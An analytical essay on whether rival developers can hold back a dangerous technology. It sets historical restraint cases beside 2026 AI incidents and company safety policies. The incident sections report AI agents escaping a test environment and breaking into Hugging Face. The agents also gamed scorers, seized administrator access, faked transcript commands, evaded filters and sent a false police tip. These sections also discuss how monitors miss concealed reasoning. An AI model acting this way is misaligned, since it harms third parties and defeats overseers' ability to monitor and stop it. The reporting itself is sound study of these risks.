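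By 1973 splicing DNA had become much easier. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, some of them competitors, asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and adding genes from animal viruses. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed, over some objections, to resume under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976 that assigned each kind of experiment a level of containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and showers. The guidelines did not have the force of law, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

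Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that everyone observed the moratorium. Cook-Deegan also knew of no breach when writing *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history for a federal bioethics commission. Nobody inspected the laboratories, so a secret breach might have gone unnoticed. But the moratorium was short and covered few experiments, and some of the people with the most to gain from breaking it had signed the letter calling for it.

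The prospect of profit put more strain on the later guidelines. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Several groups were soon racing to clone the gene for insulin. Early in 1977 a UCSF researcher cloned the rat insulin gene with a plasmid (a ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) that the NIH had not yet certified, apparently because he had misunderstood the rules. The laboratory learned of the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the clones for about a month before destroying them. The public did not learn of it until a reporter wrote about it in September. An observer in another UCSF laboratory wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

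Genentech, a new company, won the race for human insulin. It built the gene from chemicals because the guidelines did not restrict artificial genes. This got round the rules, but it was also safer, since the rules were aimed at unknown fragments of animal and viral DNA. A limit on one method of developing AI, such as pretraining, would also push rivals towards other methods, which might not be safer.

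The NIH began to relax the guidelines in late 1978. Berg reports that hundreds of millions of experiments have caused no documented harm to public health. Asilomar is good evidence that competing scientists can pause their work and resume it, but it can't show that the pause prevented a disaster. Cook-Deegan thinks scientists would have broken the guidelines more often if the rules had been more burdensome or less flexible. Berg doubts that the same approach would work today on issues that involve economic self-interest or deep moral disagreement.

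Other moratoria have been harder to end. In 1985 Congress suspended much federally funded research on fetuses until an ethics committee had examined the subject. The committee lost its funding in 1989 without reporting, and the suspension lasted until 1993. The government also wouldn't fund research on in vitro fertilisation, which went on in private centres that the government could not control or even monitor. Critics of an AI pause worry that it might turn into a ban and that the work might move out of sight, and both happened here.

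### Human cloning

In 1997 Scottish researchers announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Some fertility doctors and a company backed by a UFO cult then set out to clone people. One of the doctors, Panos Zavos, claimed to have tried with several women, none of whom became pregnant, according to First Things' *Attempts at reproductive cloning ongoing* (2006). Nobody has produced a confirmed cloned baby. Greely (2020), in *Human reproductive cloning*, found this surprising because scientists had been able to clone human embryos for nearly seven years and nobody had even announced a plan to go further.

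The law only partly explains the restraint on human reproductive cloning. France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty in 2001, but governments could not agree on whether it should also ban cloning embryos for research, and in 2005 they settled for a non-binding declaration. No international body checks for attempts to clone humans, and the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies* counts only about 46 countries with formal bans, less than a quarter of the world's total.

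A better explanation is that there is little to gain from cloning a person. Only 1% to 3% of cloning attempts produce a live birth in most mammals, according to *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, a 2024 paper on cloning monkeys. Robin Lovell-Badge, a stem cell scientist, says in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Will ‘common sense’ keep us from making human clones?* that nobody has suggested a good reason to do it. A similar taboo against gene-editing babies failed because ambition was stronger. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, whom he had created against the advice of most of his field. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

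### Soviet biological weapons

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. In 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and many other states in signing a convention that banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. The convention did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

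The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. From about 1973 it hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug developer and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed that the Americans had given up their programme, and assumed they had just hidden it better. The Americans had given it up, but the convention included no way for the Soviets to verify this.

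In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from the laboratory but could not prove it, and outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992, twenty years after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. Matthew Meselson and colleagues confirmed the cause of the outbreak in 1994 by showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

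*Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) calls the convention a remarkable achievement and notes that there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent since it took effect. The editorial doesn't mention the Soviet programme. The convention's ban on development failed for two decades in one of the two countries that mattered most, and development is what an agreement on AI would have to restrain.

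### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, the United States raced against a Soviet missile force that hardly existed. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. American analysts had photographs of only a small part of Soviet territory, so they estimated what missiles the Soviet Union could build and often assumed that it would build them.

| American intelligence estimate | Soviet long-range missiles ready to launch in mid-1961 |
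|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Actual number | about 4 |

Satellite photographs made the September correction possible. By then John F. Kennedy had won the presidency after warning of a "missile gap" during his campaign. His administration knew by the autumn of 1961 that America was well ahead, but still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would have built fewer nuclear weapons if it had known more about Soviet plans. In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), the historian Desmond Ball gives more weight to domestic politics, because the air force and its allies in Congress wanted even more missiles. The dates favour Ball's explanation, since the build-up continued after better information had removed the original reason for it. The Soviet Union, now visibly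 behind, built until it had more long-range missiles than the United States at the end of the decade.

The first part of this story fits Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's warning that a state may overestimate its rival and overinvest. The second part suggests that measuring a rival's capability may not be enough to calm a race.

### Airliners

The Boeing 737 Max is a standard example of commercial rivalry undermining safety. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a more efficient version of its best-selling airliner, and Boeing answered the following year with an update of the 737. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

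In September 2020, the majority staff of the US House transportation committee published the results of an 18-month investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX. They found that great financial pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo had led Boeing to try to cut costs and keep to the schedule. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the expense of simulator training and had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required the training. It played down the aircraft's new software to regulators and left it out of pilots' manuals. The Federal Aviation Administration had also delegated much of the certification to Boeing's own employees, and 39% of those who answered an internal survey in 2016 said they had perceived undue pressure.

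Aircraft makers have competed fiercely for generations, and flying has become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that a passenger boarding a commercial flight had a 1 in 350,000 chance of being killed in 1968–1977 and a 1 in 13.7 million chance in 2018–2022, a period that includes both 737 Max crashes. *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, a Homeland Security News Wire commentary published after Amodei's first essay, however, cites the Max as a clear precedent for self-regulation failing under competition and argues that commercial rivals rarely hold back.

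Manufacturers and airlines achieved this under common rules. Manufacturers cannot sell an airliner until a regulator certifies it. Investigators publish the causes of accidents so that competitors can learn from them. Regulators can also ground a whole fleet, as they did with the 737 Max for 20 months in the United States. At Boeing, competition did the most damage in areas where the company was in effect checking its own work.

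### Are these cases typical?

People can pick cases to suit their view of restraint, citing the Soviet programme to show that it is hopeless or Asilomar to show that it is feasible. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that history looks more favourable to the pessimists than it should, because people remember the weapons that states built far better than the ones they abandoned. His examples include radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft and Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton bomb. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need analysis.

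Maas's list shows that restraint is more common than people assume, but it can't show how often restraint succeeds, because he searched for technologies that people delayed or gave up. Some cases have little to do with danger. Electric cars, for example, lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine. Nuclear weapons are the most useful exception, because the list also includes failures of restraint there. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. But many of those states were under American pressure or protection, and neither superpower gave up its own weapons.

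The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, by the research group AI Impacts, covers a narrower class of cases, in which someone might have expected to profit substantially from a technology but held back because of harm that would mostly fall on others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three such cases: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Social norms were strongest when enforceable regulation backed them. Regulators' incentives also favored restraint, since regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful. The biggest doubt about these cases is whether anyone was really tempted, since much of the benefit would have gone to the public rather than to whoever took the risk.

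Nuclear power also suggests that holding back deployment can hold back development. Builders had fewer new plants to practice on, so they did not learn to make them cheaply. AI Impacts is unsure whether this would apply to dangerous AI, which a company might develop with little deployment.

### What went with restraint, and what AI has

The missile gap is missing from this table because neither side had agreed to hold back.

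| Restraint | Rivals | Visibility of a breach | Gain from a breach | Shared fear | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974–75 | Many laboratories, a few in the lead | On publication | Scientific priority | Strong | Held |
| Gene splicing from 1976 | Laboratories and new companies | Often late | Priority and patents | Fading | Mostly held |
| Human cloning | A few doctors and companies | If announced | Small | Strong | Held so far |
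| Soviet biological weapons | Two superpowers | Very low | Military advantage, as Moscow saw it | Weak | Broken for 20 years |
| Airliner safety | A few manufacturers | Often only after a crash | Large | Strong | Mostly held |

Restraint seems to depend less on having few rivals than one might expect. Two superpowers could not keep a treaty both had signed, while laboratories worldwide observed the moratorium of 1974. Similarly, according to Time's *Doomsday*, some physicists asked their colleagues in 1939 to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany, but the effort collapsed when Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. The small number of frontier AI developers therefore makes an agreement easier to negotiate but does not ensure that it will hold.

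Visibility would have helped most in the Soviet case. AI development is partly visible. A large data centre is hard to hide, but AI Impacts points out that outsiders may struggle to tell whether it is training an AI or updating a search engine. A developer can therefore show that it has a data centre more easily than it can show what the data centre is doing.

The profit motive seems stronger for AI than for any technology that developers have successfully abstained from. Gene splicing had no products to sell in 1974, and cloned babies have hardly any market, whereas AI developers earn money from each improvement. Maas names two other features that helped past restraint and that AI mostly lacks: a long wait for an uncertain payoff with no profits in the meantime, and control by a single institution. Trump and some prominent researchers dismiss the warnings about AI, so fear of it is only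 partly shared.

That leaves aviation as the closest commercial parallel, and the only one of these cases in which restraint survived decades of large profits. Aviation had binding rules and a regulator that could ground an aircraft, neither of which the White House accord provides. It also had crashes to learn from, which were terrible but limited in scale. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case even rules that worked as well as those for nuclear power would not be enough.

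## Incidents and tests: can developers keep control of their systems?

In 2026, AI developers began to have accidents that outsiders could study. The best-documented one hurt nobody, but it shows how AI agents behaved after they got out of their test environment.

### Why AI might escape control

The argument that advanced systems could escape human control has three steps:

1. Training rewards a model for results, so the model may learn to pursue whatever earned the reward instead of what its developers intended.
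2. Computers, credentials and money help with almost any goal, and so does staying switched on. A capable system may therefore seek these things even if nobody trained it to.
3. As systems become more capable and do more of the work, people understand less of what they do, and notice misbehaviour later or not at all.

If all this is true of one system at once, people may discover what it is doing only when they can no longer stop it. A model with the wrong goals but little ability is just a nuisance, and people can manage a very capable model as long as they can see what it is doing and are willing to switch it off.

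An AI system escapes from a test when it acts outside the environment that people have confined it to. An escape is much less serious than a lasting loss of control, and it might do no harm at all. A catastrophe is defined by the harm it does, and the legal definition that Anthropic (2026) recommends refers to "significant death, injury, or damage". A criminal could cause a catastrophe even with an AI system that obeys perfectly.

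### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unusually persistent unreleased research model, could break into software. It ran them as agents, which are copies of a model that use software tools to carry out a task by themselves. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking so it could see what the models were able to do, and tried to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet.

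The isolation failed. The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of these agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

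Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started found the board, but most of those that did joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. At least one agent called it malicious and stayed out.

METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the program that scored them worked. Many had tasks with no solution. Within hours they had found a way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool it. About 700 agents attacked the company to get past this check, which OpenAI had never set up. OpenAI describes the motive as a search for solutions to copy. If METR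 is right, the agents were doing something closer to evading oversight, although METR found no agent whose stated aim was to deceive people rather than the scorer.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face then cut them off and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and linked it to the attack a day later. By then, agents had also gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

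Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signals. Agents in training began leaving each other messages in mid-May, and around 26 May an internal team noticed the messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down a shared service. OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service. The company made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

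OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, could redact non-public information and did not let the investigators run the research model. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to cover both questions, which could take weeks or months. METR also admits that wanting companies to remain willing to invite investigators affected some drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

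### What the agents had learned in training

OpenAI's review of its training runs is the best evidence for the first step. In one task, an agent had to recreate software that it could test only from outside. It found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and received a reward, so training made such behaviour more likely. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time, and was also rewarded.

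OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised probing became more common over training runs that contributed to the research model. In one run, agents contacted each other without permission about as often at the end as at the beginning, but serious cases, such as sharing data they should not have, rose sharply. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an approved tool, and thinks the agents generalised from this to using improvised channels.

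This supports the first step on a small scale. OpenAI wanted agents that solve problems, and its training partly produced agents that get high scores. The evidence does not show that the agents acquired any larger ambition. The design of the test also mattered a lot. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

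### Access and persistence

The agents collected credentials that strangers had left exposed on the internet and gave themselves powers that OpenAI had not granted. During the clean-up, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access. Access can therefore outlast the agents that first obtained it, even if none of them tries to survive.

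There is less evidence that the agents tried to keep themselves running. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to wreck their own runs, because the results would help the others. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left. Activity against Hugging Face fell on 12 July, after many runs had ended and the attack had produced little that helped fool the scorer. This behaviour fits a common objection to the second step, that a system with a limited task has little use for lasting power. But Amodei calls the swarm a "fanatically devoted collective" because its members were willing to sacrifice themselves, and a group of agents can be persistent even if its members are not.

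### How well people can follow what agents do

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in text called the chain of thought. In July, the agents wrote openly there about cheating and faking records. OpenAI says the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It had previously focused such monitoring on its own staff's use of coding agents. So with these models, people failed to notice mainly because nobody was checking the chains of thought in time.

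That may get harder. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case they failed to make clear that an action was plainly malicious. METR saw no sign that the reading agents lied but could not rule it out.

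The records may also become less reliable. Some agents learned to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, always in small and obvious tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs or different kinds of tampering. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before it published its own.

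Developers also have to be careful about how they use chains of thought in training, because a model penalized for incriminating reasoning may learn to leave it out. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who used to work at Anthropic, expects models to become much better at concealment within 6 to 12 months, according to Denar.mk's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*, a Macedonian article based on one in Science Focus.

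AI already does much of the work of overseeing Anthropic's AI agents, according to the company's figures. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An automated monitor checked every action before agents took it. In a month, it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion actions, or one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them to people.

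### Other incidents in 2026

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some of them as early as April, according to the Anadolu Agency. Amodei calls the incidents at other companies, including his own, similar to OpenAI's but less severe. In August, a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on 122 test runs described unauthorised actions by OpenAI and Anthropic agents. One agent tried to trick a person into running malicious code (Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*). The deception that METR found in the Hugging Face attack was instead aimed at a scoring program.

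Some of the targets were public bodies. In June an OpenAI agent reportedly gained access to non-public data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Denar.mk, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a forensic investigation into whether other government systems were affected. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, submitted a federal form after being told not to, and exploited a flaw in a state website to get data without paying.

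Agents made by other companies have behaved similarly. A security firm found that two xAI agents tried 31 times in five days to get into its employees' accounts, without success. One agent's owner had told it four times not to act on its own. Meta's agent Muse read private messages that at least one employee had not agreed to share, which Meta called an isolated incident. Both cases appear in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*.

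In an October experiment, the research company Trajectory Labs deliberately put about 40 agents under pressure by asking them for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and repeatedly telling them never to give up. The agents began probing the real website of Epoch AI, the organisation that runs the mathematics test. When the researchers moved them to a copy of the site, some recognised the substitution and went back to the original. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, the source of this account, adds that Epoch could not confirm Trajectory's statement that the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Few customers would give such instructions, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often agents do this in ordinary use.

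Nobody has a reliable count of such events. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a September Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, but many may be trivial. People also blame AI for things it did not do. After outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator in November, the Homeland Security Secretary passed on a contact's theory that superintelligence was responsible. Investigators and the companies traced the outages to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

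### Early loss of control, or ordinary negligence?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell counts the July events among "significant loss of control events" because the agents took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, a United Nations scientific panel uses the term when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By that standard, OpenAI lost control of some agents for days or weeks. But it began stopping the tests soon after the alarm on 19 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. So this was an escape and at most a temporary loss of control. However, OpenAI found another version of the model still running on 29 July, which suggests that a model is harder to switch off when a company does not know everywhere it is running.

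A second reading is that OpenAI was careless. A dozen states are suing the company, and California accuses it of knowingly testing, without proper oversight, models that were very good at hacking. The security expert Bruce Schneier compares a company that releases an AI agent to a dog's owner, who can't escape blame by saying that the dog went rogue. OpenAI's own experiments give this reading some support. When the company repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in its products, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. These results are preliminary, and developers will still need to test models without some of their safeguards to find out what the models can do.

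Negligence is compatible with Amodei's warning, because a careless company with a more capable model could lose control for much longer. If staff had left the tests running to keep up with rivals, the negligence would also support the claim that competition lowers safety effort. OpenAI does not say that they did, and METR's inquiry did not cover the company's safeguards.

Others stress how little harm the attack did. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of it, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Hugging Face found no sign that the attack had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The harm was small, but Hugging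 Face contained the attack before OpenAI knew about it, and a target with weaker defences might have taken longer to do so.

If bad configuration was the main problem, incidents should become rarer and milder as developers repair their test environments. The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI paused training again in September. On 18 November it disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that training the model to resist malicious instructions caused this behaviour, but is not sure. Incident counts will be hard to compare over time because OpenAI only began publishing regular reports on such behaviour in September.

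### How much AI speeds up AI research

Developers are more likely to lose control if AI systems build their own successors, because people would have less time to study each model and would know less about how it came to behave as it does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) both acknowledge this risk. *Research acceleration* also says that OpenAI has not yet worked out how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely and with aligned systems.

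Anthropic rates its research work on a scale from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and none had reached AL5. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal messages and documents, so outsiders cannot easily check them.

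OpenAI says that, by its own measurement, it reached its goal in September of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours needed at least one human intervention. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day that its researchers worked. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as three days of research output, but OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, not what they achieved.

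Research does not speed up in proportion to the amount of work agents do. Suppose AI does four-fifths of a 100-day project ten times faster and people do the rest at the old speed. The project then takes 80/10 + 20 = 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days. Experiments also need computing power, which agents can't supply by doing more work.

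In the newest estimate of the overall effect, from an October assessment of Anthropic, METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has about doubled, according to Globaia. Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling. METR's measure of progress is higher than Anthropic's published one mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR also says the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

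Safety research could speed up too, if companies give it enough computing power. In a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its research computing for safety. Within the computing used for research that AI itself carried out, the safety share was 12% (CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counts work as capability research if it helps safety and capability equally. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR reached any conclusions on it.

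Whether faster research leads to a runaway process depends on whether AI speeds up research by more than enough to offset ideas getting harder to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of AI capability makes research 1.5 times as fast, but each doubling needs 1.2 times as much research as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 12 × 1.2 / 1.5 = 9.6 months and the one after that 7.7. The intervals keep shrinking until something like a shortage of chips stops them. If each doubling instead needs twice as much research as the last, the intervals are 12, 16 and 21 months, and progress slows down even though AI is helping more and more. In both cases, research goes faster than it would without AI, so METR's estimate can't show which case Anthropic is in. Finding out would take repeated measurements over several generations of models.

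## How companies have behaved under competition

Developers that want more time to study their systems must take it while their rivals keep working. Their behavior in that situation is better evidence of how companies respond to competition than a race simulated in a laboratory experiment, because the money and the danger are real. But outsiders see only part of that behavior, mostly through announcements and leaks.

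### How close the race is

Epoch AI combines each language model's results on many tests into one score, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, at a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

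These figures make the race look closer than it is, because they count models rather than companies. In Epoch's list of record-setting reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 follows its own o1-mini, and its o3-pro follows o3, so a company can stay in front for longer than any of its models. Some changes in the lead may also be noise. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook o1 by two points, but their margins of error overlap.

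Open-weight models are further behind. Epoch finds that the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January 2026. An earlier Epoch estimate was three months. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months, so the lag depends a good deal on how it is measured. On hacking tasks, the best open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Chinese models, open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

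A leading developer that stops for two months may therefore lose first place to another American company, but it would probably stay ahead of the open-weight models.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In September 2023, Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its safety procedures. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry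 should do, and adds regular public reports on risk.

This is the clearest case of competition weakening a restraint, because the company itself gave its rivals as the reason. How much restraint was lost is less clear, since Anthropic had not announced a pause under the old pledge, and the pledge already had an exception. The October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

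Other developers have similar clauses. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 warned that the company's adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says that if a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Meta's framework has a similar effect because it counts a model as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, a condition that is less likely to be met once a rival's model can do the same.

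The reasoning behind these clauses works better for misuse than for loss of control. If a criminal can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, a second model that gives the same help adds little danger. But each system that might escape control is a separate source of risk. If two rival companies each build a system with an independent 5% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 10%.

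Under the clauses, one careless developer could also give a second a reason to relax its safeguards, which could then give a third a reason to do the same. Defenders of the clauses can answer that a conditional promise is more believable than an absolute one, as Anthropic's experience suggests. A developer in an assurance game would make that kind of promise, but it would need to be just as ready to tighten its safeguards when rivals tightened theirs.

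### Less time for testing, and late documents

OpenAI said it spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4. In May 2024 it launched GPT-4o, a day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post later reported that staff had been under pressure to finish the safety tests in about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers now had days to test a new model, when they had once had months, and that people familiar with the work blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had automated many of its tests.

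GPT-4 had no close rival and the later models did, so comparing how OpenAI tested them roughly shows how the same company behaves under weak and strong competition. But other things also changed between the models. OpenAI had learned from earlier models which tests mattered, and automated tests take less time. Automation explains only why testing could be faster, though, since a company under no pressure could have used the time it saved to test more.

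In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new team working on the control of superintelligence a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received its share. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was in a position to know, but he was in dispute with the company's leaders and soon joined Anthropic.

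AI companies often published safety documents late in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, calling the early release experimental, and published the first account of its safety tests about three weeks later. xAI missed its own May deadline for a finished safety framework, released Grok 4 in July and did not publish a report on the model until August. Because of such delays, outsiders could not check the safety tests while the first customers were using the models, though a late document does not prove that the tests themselves were late or poor.

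### Pauses and delays in 2026

Companies under competition have also held back. These are the main cases:

| Measure | Stated reason | Length | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Security after the Hugging Face attack | Two weeks, with the largest planned run on hold until 28 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release |
| OpenAI, September | An agent evaded a network filter | No end date announced | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models |
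| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | No new date announced | Public release planned for October |
| Anthropic, November | A higher standard of safety, with no incident | At least six weeks | Pretraining of its next model |

The August pause seems to have done OpenAI little harm. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting the run it had paused. But its rivals did not wait. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September.

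The September pause was much broader. According to the Press Trust of India, it followed an incident on 20 September in which an agent in training got past a filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents in the summer, when agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. The competitive harm it reported is hard to see in its sales. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI was telling investors that growth had accelerated since the launch of Astra. But customers pay for existing models, so a pause in training would mainly hurt sales later, if the next model is late or weaker than a rival's.

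The Wall Street Journal first reported the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters. The decision to shelve it is weaker evidence of sacrifice, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. A company that cared only about profit might have made the same choice.

All three of OpenAI's measures responded to something that had gone wrong in its own systems. Anthropic's delay is the only measure in the table that the company presents as purely preventive. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 employees, including some of its senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects, on top of dozens it had already moved. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Its current models remain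 available during the delay, so the company does not immediately lose sales.

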